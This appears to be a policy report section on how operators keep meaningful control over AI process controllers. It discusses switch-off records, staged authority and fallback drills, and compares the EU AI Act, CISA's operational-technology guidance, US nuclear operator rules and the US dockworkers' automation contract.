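Neve argues that AI should only assist, because process control has to be deterministic, meaning that the same conditions always produce the same action. This is a strong argument for keeping AI out of emergency shutdown systems, but a weaker one against all direct control by AI, since Yokkaichi's AI works inside limits and interlocks that do not depend on it.

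If operators follow Ashcraft's rule, a controller's benefits depend on how often they can explain it. A controller that saves 30% while running but is switched off half the time saves only about 15%. ENEOS reported no manual takeovers in the 35-day trial, but none of the three companies has published a long-term record of how often operators turned the AI off and why.

A plant should keep such a record. Frequent switch-offs could mean that the controller is poor, that its limits are wrong or that nobody has taught operators how it works. A record with no switch-offs is ambiguous too, because operators may have stopped checking. Ashcraft's rule protects a plant only if its operators notice odd actions and try to explain them. The operator who could only say that the APC had cut the feed was using a kind of controller that engineers can usually explain.

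### What 400 executives reported

In March 2026, Schneider Electric, which sells automation, published a survey of 400 energy and chemical executives in 12 countries. Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* quotes a Schneider executive saying that organisations already operate at 70% autonomy and plan to reach 80% by 2030. The 70% figure is not the share of work done by machines, which the survey did not measure.

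The percentages come from a five-level maturity scale. The average was 3.52 for the present and 4.02 for 2030, and dividing by five gives roughly 70% and 80%. If the lowest level counted as zero autonomy, the figures would be 63% and 76%. The present average lies between level 3, where technology controls specific scenarios and alerts people to unexpected events, and level 4, where it can correct some problems itself but still needs people for repairs and resets. Operators may therefore still handle much of what goes wrong at "70% autonomy".

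The survey provides even less information about staff attitudes. Twenty-seven per cent of the executives named organisational resistance as a barrier, fewer than named high upfront costs (34%) or old systems (30%). That figure doesn't show how many employees resist, and the resistance could also come from managers or engineers. An executive might call it resistance when an operator turns off a controller that nobody can explain, although Ashcraft would say the operator was doing the job properly.

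### Steps, limits and a way back

ENEOS and Google both gave AI authority in steps, and Ford recommends the same approach. A company can test a controller on a simulator, let it advise operators, then give it one task within narrow limits and widen those limits if the results are good. At each step, people can find mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

The advisory step has to end eventually, because reviewing recommendations tires operators. If Yokkaichi's AI made a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators reviewed about 17,500 of them in six months. Nobody can give that many recommendations equal attention, and the nuclear simulator experiments showed that a high rate of correct approvals can easily hide missed errors. Before letting the AI set the controls, a company should check which recommendations operators rejected, whether they were right to do so, and which bad recommendations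 they accepted.

A plant should also be able to reduce the controller's authority. A new raw material, a replaced sensor or a rebuilt pump could make the controller's learned model less accurate, and the plant could return it to giving advice until operators have seen how it performs. ENEOS found that its model still worked after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, which is encouraging, but the result is for one column.

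Fixed limits need a rule about who can change them. Google told the public in 2014 that machine learning would not take over. In 2018 it gave AI control of data centre cooling and announced that it would widen the AI's limits as the technology matured. The company may have had good reasons each time, but an operator who accepts a small role for AI can fairly ask how long it will stay small. A plant could require a written reason and the operators' agreement before anyone widens a limit.

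Finally, plants need to test the return to conventional control. Luo and colleagues did this as a side effect of their experiment. They alternated between the AI and the conventional controller every day for three months, apart from a pause at one site, so staff had frequent proof that the old controller still worked. They excluded the first two hours of data after each switch because the previous controller's effects could carry over. A plant that switches only in emergencies would have to deal with any such effects during the emergency.

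Google tests its power supply by turning equipment off. Pellerzi describes an exercise in which staff refuelled a site's generators as if in a real emergency. Their plans had assumed a full truck of 7,200 gallons but had not allowed for the time needed to unload it. The truck could pump at most 300 gallons a minute, so unloading took at least 24 minutes, and the hoses and the security gate added more. He was talking about diesel, but a plan for taking over from an AI controller could easily omit the same kind of delay.

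At Yokkaichi, a realistic test would have people control the column again from time to time. If each of four crews ran it by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, people would be in control about 4% of the time, and the steam saving would fall from 40% to about 38%, based on the companies' own figures. That is a small loss for keeping every crew in practice, as long as the product stays within specification. If it doesn't, the test will have shown that manual control no longer works as a fallback.

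## Laws, guidance and agreements that reserve a role for operators

A company that automates a plant can usually decide how often its operators practise, what their screens show and when they may switch a controller off. In some industries, a law, a regulator or a union contract limits these choices. The European Union's AI Act, guidance on industrial AI from nine security agencies, US rules for nuclear operators and a contract for US dockworkers all reserve a role for people, but they protect different parts of that role.

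### The objection to requiring a human

Suppose a regulation requires an operator to approve every move an AI controller makes, and the company complies by adding an "approve" button. A new move arrives every 20 seconds and the screen shows only the new valve position, so the operator approves them all. The log then lists the operator's name beside every decision, even though the operator changed none of them.

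An operator in this position could easily become another of Elish's moral crumple zones, taking the blame for a system they could hardly control. Elish's other main case, besides Three Mile Island, is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with a rare and difficult task. An oversight law can make this kind of blame more likely because it names a person as the safeguard, which makes it easy to conclude after an accident that the person failed.

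Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Drawing on earlier research, Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable, since officials can point to the person who is supposed to be checking it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before putting the algorithm into use, but he does not conclude that governments should remove the person.

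Oversight may work better in a control room than in a court or a welfare office. An operator can compare a temperature with a second sensor, see within minutes what a correction does, and practise on a simulator, while a judge who overrules a risk score may never learn who was right. These advantages do not ensure that operators notice problems. The students who supervised a simulated nuclear plant missed many of the low gauges even though they could see their instruments.

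Another reply is that operators get blamed even without an oversight law, as they were in 1979, and that a legal duty at least gives them something to cite when they ask for training or authority. Whether it does depends on what the duty contains. A law could require evidence that the oversight works, much as Green proposes, but that evidence would be hard to collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that a checklist is simple but oversight that doesn't work may pass it, while testing real people takes far more resources and gives results that depend on the setting.

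A rule meets the objection if it secures the four parts of meaningful control (information, skill, time and authority) and makes responsibility fair, so that operators answer only for what they could realistically have changed. The "approve" button does not secure information, time or fair responsibility, and it gives operators authority they cannot use.

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers and employers

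The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes oversight duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to enable them to:

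- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It requires separate confirmation by two people for some biometric identification, but not for industrial control. An AI controller that moves valves by itself could therefore comply with Article 14 while its operator remains on the loop.

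The duty on automation bias is the weakest item because it covers only awareness. An operator can know that people rely too much on machines and still accept a wrong recommendation after a thousand right ones. Article 14 also does not specify how much time an overseer needs. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in three seconds, but the operator would be relying on that interpretation.

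Article 14's stop button provision would ensure that operators at a plant like Yokkaichi could stop the AI, but not that anyone could still take over its work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is close to the definition of meaningful control, and it is the strongest part of the Act for operators. But the competence to oversee an AI is not obviously the same as the competence to run the process without it. The deployer is also free to decide how to use its own resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. A short course on the AI's screens might be enough to comply, even if the operators' manual skill continued to fade.

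Article 26 also requires the company to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines. The company must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Because this duty falls on the company, it gives no explicit protection to an operator who turns the AI off and loses the plant a day's production. An operator whose employer gave them the authority to turn it off would still have a good argument for protection.

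Companies must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. After an accident, the logs could help an operator by showing, for instance, that only eight seconds passed between a warning and the damage. They could equally hurt the operator by showing that he or she clicked "approve". A fair judgment depends on the log recording what the operator could see as well as what the operator did.

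Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. Article 26 does not require the employer to ask for their opinion or agreement, although national law may. At the chemical plant Vegter and colleagues studied, managers left operators out of the decision about a tool. Even if the tool had been high-risk, the managers could have met this duty by announcing their decision before the tool was used.

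### Which control rooms the Act covers

An AI system can be high-risk because of how a company uses it or because it is part of a regulated product. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants, refineries and paper mills are not on the list, though some AI in their equipment could be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

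Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition to exclude systems used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies, whatever its purpose.

These two rules can conflict for a controller that saves energy. A company could describe Google's cooling AI as an optimiser to exclude it, but the exclusion would not apply if a failure could overheat equipment and start a fire. A controller with independent interlocks, like the one at Yokkaichi, would have a better case for exclusion, because the interlocks should keep the process safe even if the AI fails. This gives companies a sensible reason to build protection that does not depend on AI, but operators of an excluded system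 would have no right under the Act to the training and authority that Article 26 describes.

The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on what counts as high-risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft adds the condition that a government must have designated the company as a "critical entity". The same AI could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, before the EU adopted the amendment, so the details may change.

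The draft's examples from the electricity grid, on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, show how narrow the category is:

| What the AI does | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage, as one of several safety measures | No |
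| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision | No |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. An operator who checks an anomaly usually does so to decide whether the grid is stable or whether to shut something down. A supplier that wanted to avoid the high-risk rules could describe its product in the terms of the second example.

The European Commission reasons that the outage warning system does not act by itself and that a false warning cannot cause an outage. But a missing warning can also do harm, because operators who have relied on such a system for years may look less carefully for trouble and may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the grid is safe. In its draft, the Commission assumes that other safety measures would still protect the grid, which is reasonable only if those measures do not also depend on operators whom the warning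 system has made less attentive.

The forecasting example resembles the first step of automatic balancing in the Nordic grid. According to the draft, a malfunction could affect grid stability, but there is no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

Several of these exclusions apply partly because an operator checks the tool's output. Once a tool is excluded, the company has no duty under Article 26 to ensure that the operator has the competence, training and authority to check it. The Commission's best defence is that applying the full set of duties to every forecast would be costly, and some companies would do without useful warnings as a result. A lighter rule could avoid this by requiring only that companies citing human checking as a safeguard show that it works.

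The European Union moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements in 2026 and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. The new requirements must reflect Article 14, so machines will still have to be designed so that people can oversee them. The Commission's instructions do not mention Article 26, which covers assigning oversight to competent people. Unless another law covers this, the maker of an AI-controlled machine may have to supply a stop button without the factory having to assign it to someone competent.

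### Dates and older systems

None of these oversight duties applied in December 2026. The duties for critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still developing the rest. Companies preparing for Article 14 therefore know that oversight must be effective but have no official standard for demonstrating it.

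The duties also do not apply to systems already in use when they take effect, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a private grid company that installs a high-risk AI system in November 2027 could run it for 20 years without complying with Articles 14 and 26 if the design stays the same. New units of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is less clear how the exemption would work for a controller that keeps learning, since its behaviour can change a great deal while its documented design stays the same.

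The AI literacy duty already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The amendment weakened it. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but they are explicitly not required to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For an operator with a new forecasting tool, this duty may be the only part of the Act that helps.

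### Guidance from nine security agencies

The AI Act is legally binding but excludes many control rooms. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance that covers far more of them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies in the US, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. It is mainly about machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes.

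The guidance deals with loss of skill more directly than the AI Act does. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI or another system fails. It recommends maintaining those skills and teaching staff to check the AI's output by other means, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. But the guidance sets no minimum hours of practice and requires no test, so a company could follow it with a monthly exercise or just a slide presentation.

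It recommends limiting how far AI actively runs equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. For AI that changes control logic, it describes a compromise in which the company can set conditions that bring in a person, such as a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. For example, an AI might be free to move a tank's set point between 76 and 84 °C, but need approval to go outside that range or whenever two thermometers differ by more than 2 degrees.

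Such conditions would spare operators from approving hundreds of routine moves. But operators would then step in mainly for unusual cases, with less recent practice. CISA lists maintaining human training among the benefits of having people in the loop, but approving an AI's decision exercises judgment more than manual control. A plant that adopted these conditions would still need to schedule practice separately.

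The advice on fallback is the most practical part. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The company should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before that happens, and its emergency plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. When it buys equipment that contains AI, the company should specify in the contract when particular AI features can be switched off, and keep control over doing so. The guidance mostly uses "operator" to mean the company that owns the plant, so this last recommendation protects the company against its supplier, and the person on shift benefits only if the company gives them that control.

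CISA also tells companies to compare an AI's false alarms with how often real faults occur, which affects whether operators can use its warnings. Suppose a plant has 10 real faults in 10,000 checks. An AI that catches all 10 and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the other checks will produce about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. An operator who has learned to ignore the alarms and misses a real fault has made an understandable mistake, but an investigator who knew only that the AI had given a warning might call it negligence.

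The guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". In context, "humans" means everyone who makes and uses the tools, though someone could misuse the line to blame the person at the panel. CISA wants companies to define the roles of developers, data owners and users before an incident, partly to avoid confusion over who is responsible. It also recommends logging the AI under its own identity, separate from any person or other machine. This would help operators because nobody could later mistake the AI's actions for theirs.

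### Licences and simulator tests for nuclear operators

US nuclear rules go much further, because operators must show that they can do the job. At a conventional nuclear plant, only people individually licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and trainees under supervision may handle the reactor's controls. Section 50.54 of the commission's regulations also sets a minimum number of licensed people per shift, so a company cannot decide by itself to replace any of them with automation.

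Part 55 of the regulations requires a candidate for a licence to pass a written examination and an operating test. Licensed operators then follow a requalification programme in cycles of up to two years, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every cycle. The programme also lists events that they have to practise, some every year and the rest every two years. Crews rehearse losses of coolant on a simulator, because no company would cause one in a real reactor.

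To keep a licence active, an operator must also do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. This is about 19 or 20 hours a month, somewhat more than British air traffic controllers need. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to normal duty. But when a reactor runs steadily for months, an operator may adjust very little in seven shifts. The simulator therefore does more than the shift requirement to prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

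In an emergency, staff may depart from the conditions of a plant's licence if they must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would be adequate. At an operating plant, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. Approval therefore has to come from someone with recent, tested knowledge of the plant, and a manager without a licence cannot give it.

The information and time operators have depend more on the plant's design than on the licence. After Three Mile Island, the commission required control rooms to have a display of the most important safety measurements. When a safety analysis relies on a manual action, reviewers compare the time available with the time a crew needs. If a crew needs 12 minutes to find and close a valve and only 10 are available, the designers have to automate the action or change the plant.

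Responsibility is harder to judge. The commission can take action against an individual operator's licence, so operators have more to lose personally than most industrial workers. But managers have to respect the licence as a reason to refuse an unsafe instruction, and a separate rule forbids companies from punishing employees for raising safety concerns. It is also fairer to hold operators responsible for a mistake after this much training than if their employer had never let them practise.

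Part 53, a newer framework meant for advanced reactors, relaxes some of these requirements for plants that depend less on operators. The version the commission proposed in October 2024 distinguished plants that need operators to limit the effects of an accident from plants whose design does this without them. Operators at the second kind of plant would hold a general licence instead of individual licences from the commission, and would qualify through a training and examination programme that their company ran under the commission's rules. They would still have to monitor the plant and be able to shut down the reactor. Companies would submit a staffing plan, supported by an analysis of the work, instead of meeting a fixed minimum crew size.

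This is consistent with Bainbridge's advice, since training people for an intervention they will never have to make achieves little. Part 53 would relax the rules where a plant is safe without its operators, whereas the EU's draft guidelines would apply fewer rules partly because an operator is there to check. Lowering the requirements for operators is easier to justify when their actions are not needed than when their checking is the reason the system counts as low-risk.

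The weak point in the Part 53 approach is the designers' claim that nobody needs to act, which they make before the plant has run and which may be wrong. If a "self-reliant" reactor turned out to need a person, its crew's training would have had less demanding oversight than that of an older plant's crew. A regulator could reduce this risk by starting with the stricter requirements and relaxing them as the reactor built up an operating record.

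### The contract that limits automation at US ports

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won their limits on automation through bargaining, whereas nuclear rules come from a regulator. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024. The strike ended with an agreement on pay, and the union then spent months negotiating over automation with the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents shipping lines and port employers from Maine to Texas. Union members ratified a six-year contract in February 2025.

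The contract keeps a ban on full automation, which the previous contract had defined as equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment, subject to agreement on staffing and worker protections. When the two sides announced the deal in January 2025, they said it would protect existing jobs and set a framework for new technology that would create more jobs.

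The dockworkers' contract is a useful case because it gives them a say in whether automation is introduced at all, which operators in the process industries rarely have. Their work does differ from control-room work. For example, a crane can usually stop with its load in the air, while a chemical reaction cannot be paused in the same way.

On paper, the agreement protects jobs much more than control. During the negotiations, Dennis Daggett, a senior union official, used a rail-mounted stacking crane to show how far "semi-automated" can go. He estimated that about 95% of the crane's work was already automatic. It lifted, moved and stacked containers by itself, and a person controlled only the last six feet as a container came down onto a truck.

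The worker has real control over those six feet, where the crane is most likely to injure someone because a truck driver may be underneath. But the crane would also comply with a ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction" if the worker only pressed a button to confirm that the truck was in place. The definition does not require the worker to see what the crane is doing during the other 95%, to know how to run it by hand, or to have time to stop it.

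Still, protecting jobs can protect control indirectly. When a system fails, a port that has kept its crane drivers has more people available who have moved containers manually. A staffing agreement also addresses the fear of having too few colleagues in an emergency, which came up at the chemical plant Vegter and colleagues studied. Bargaining before new equipment arrives gives workers a chance to ask for things the definition leaves out, such as practice or a better view of the crane.

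The effect fades if the jobs stay but the work changes. Suppose a port keeps its 100 crane drivers but moves them to consoles where they handle the last six feet. After ten years of retirements and new hires, it might still have 100 well-paid workers but hardly anyone who could stack containers manually. To protect control as well, a contract would have to specify how much manual work each worker does.

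There are good reasons to protect jobs for their own sake, and the union's members voted to do so. Employers argue that semi-automated cranes let a port handle more containers on the same land, so the limits may also raise costs for everyone who ships goods. But an agreement about jobs addresses only one of operators' fears about automation, and a plant should not copy it expecting to resolve the others.

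### Five conditions, four instruments

The entries in this table are judgments about what each instrument secures for the person on shift. The AI Act column applies only to high-risk systems that are not machinery, and only once the Act's duties take effect. The nuclear column covers conventional plants, not those that would qualify for the relaxed rules in Part 53.

| Does it secure... | EU AI Act | Security agencies' guidance | US nuclear rules | Ports contract |
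|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information? | Yes, as a design duty | Recommended | Yes | No |
| Skill? | Partly: for overseeing the AI, not clearly for running the process | Recommended, with no minimum | Yes, with regular tests | Only indirectly, by keeping experienced staff |
| Time? | Only by implication | Partly: it warns of fast problems and suggests points for intervention | Mostly, through reviews of the design | No |
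| Authority? | Yes, including a way to stop the AI | Recommended, mainly for the company | Yes | Over new equipment through the union, not over a running machine |
| Fair responsibility? | Partly: logs, but no protection for the overseer | Partly: defined roles and separate logs for the AI | Partly: protection for raising concerns, but a personal licence at risk | No |

The nuclear rules are the best and the most expensive to follow. A nuclear company can afford a full copy of its control room and a training department, but a small waterworks with four operators cannot, and requiring both would probably lead it to give up either the AI or the operators. It could still adopt the cheaper requirements, such as a minimum number of hours at manual control and a yearly test on a few important failures. The nuclear rules also developed for a few similar kinds of plant, whereas the AI Act has to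 cover traffic lights, water pipes and power grids in the same two articles. That breadth explains some of the Act's vagueness, and the missing standards could supply the detail.

Rules can more easily give operators the authority to intervene than enough time to do so. A company can show an inspector a stop button, but it has to test people to find out whether ten seconds is long enough for them to use it. This may be why the AI Act describes the means of intervention in detail but only implies that operators need time to intervene.

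None of the four instruments fully secures fair responsibility, because none clearly protects an operator who turns off an AI in good faith and is later proved wrong, or one who leaves it on because the screen gave no reason to doubt it. Operators who expect blame either way have little reason to use their judgment, so this omission can weaken the authority that the AI Act and the nuclear rules give them.

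Testing the takeover could help fill this gap. Suppose a company relies on operators to stop a fault within two minutes. Before the AI goes into service, 20 operators face the fault without warning on a simulator, and 12 of them fail to stop it in time. The company now knows its safeguard does not work, and it has to slow the process, improve the display or install an automatic trip. If it does none of these and an operator later fails in the same way, the test results are evidence that most of the operator's colleagues would have failed too and that the company knew this.
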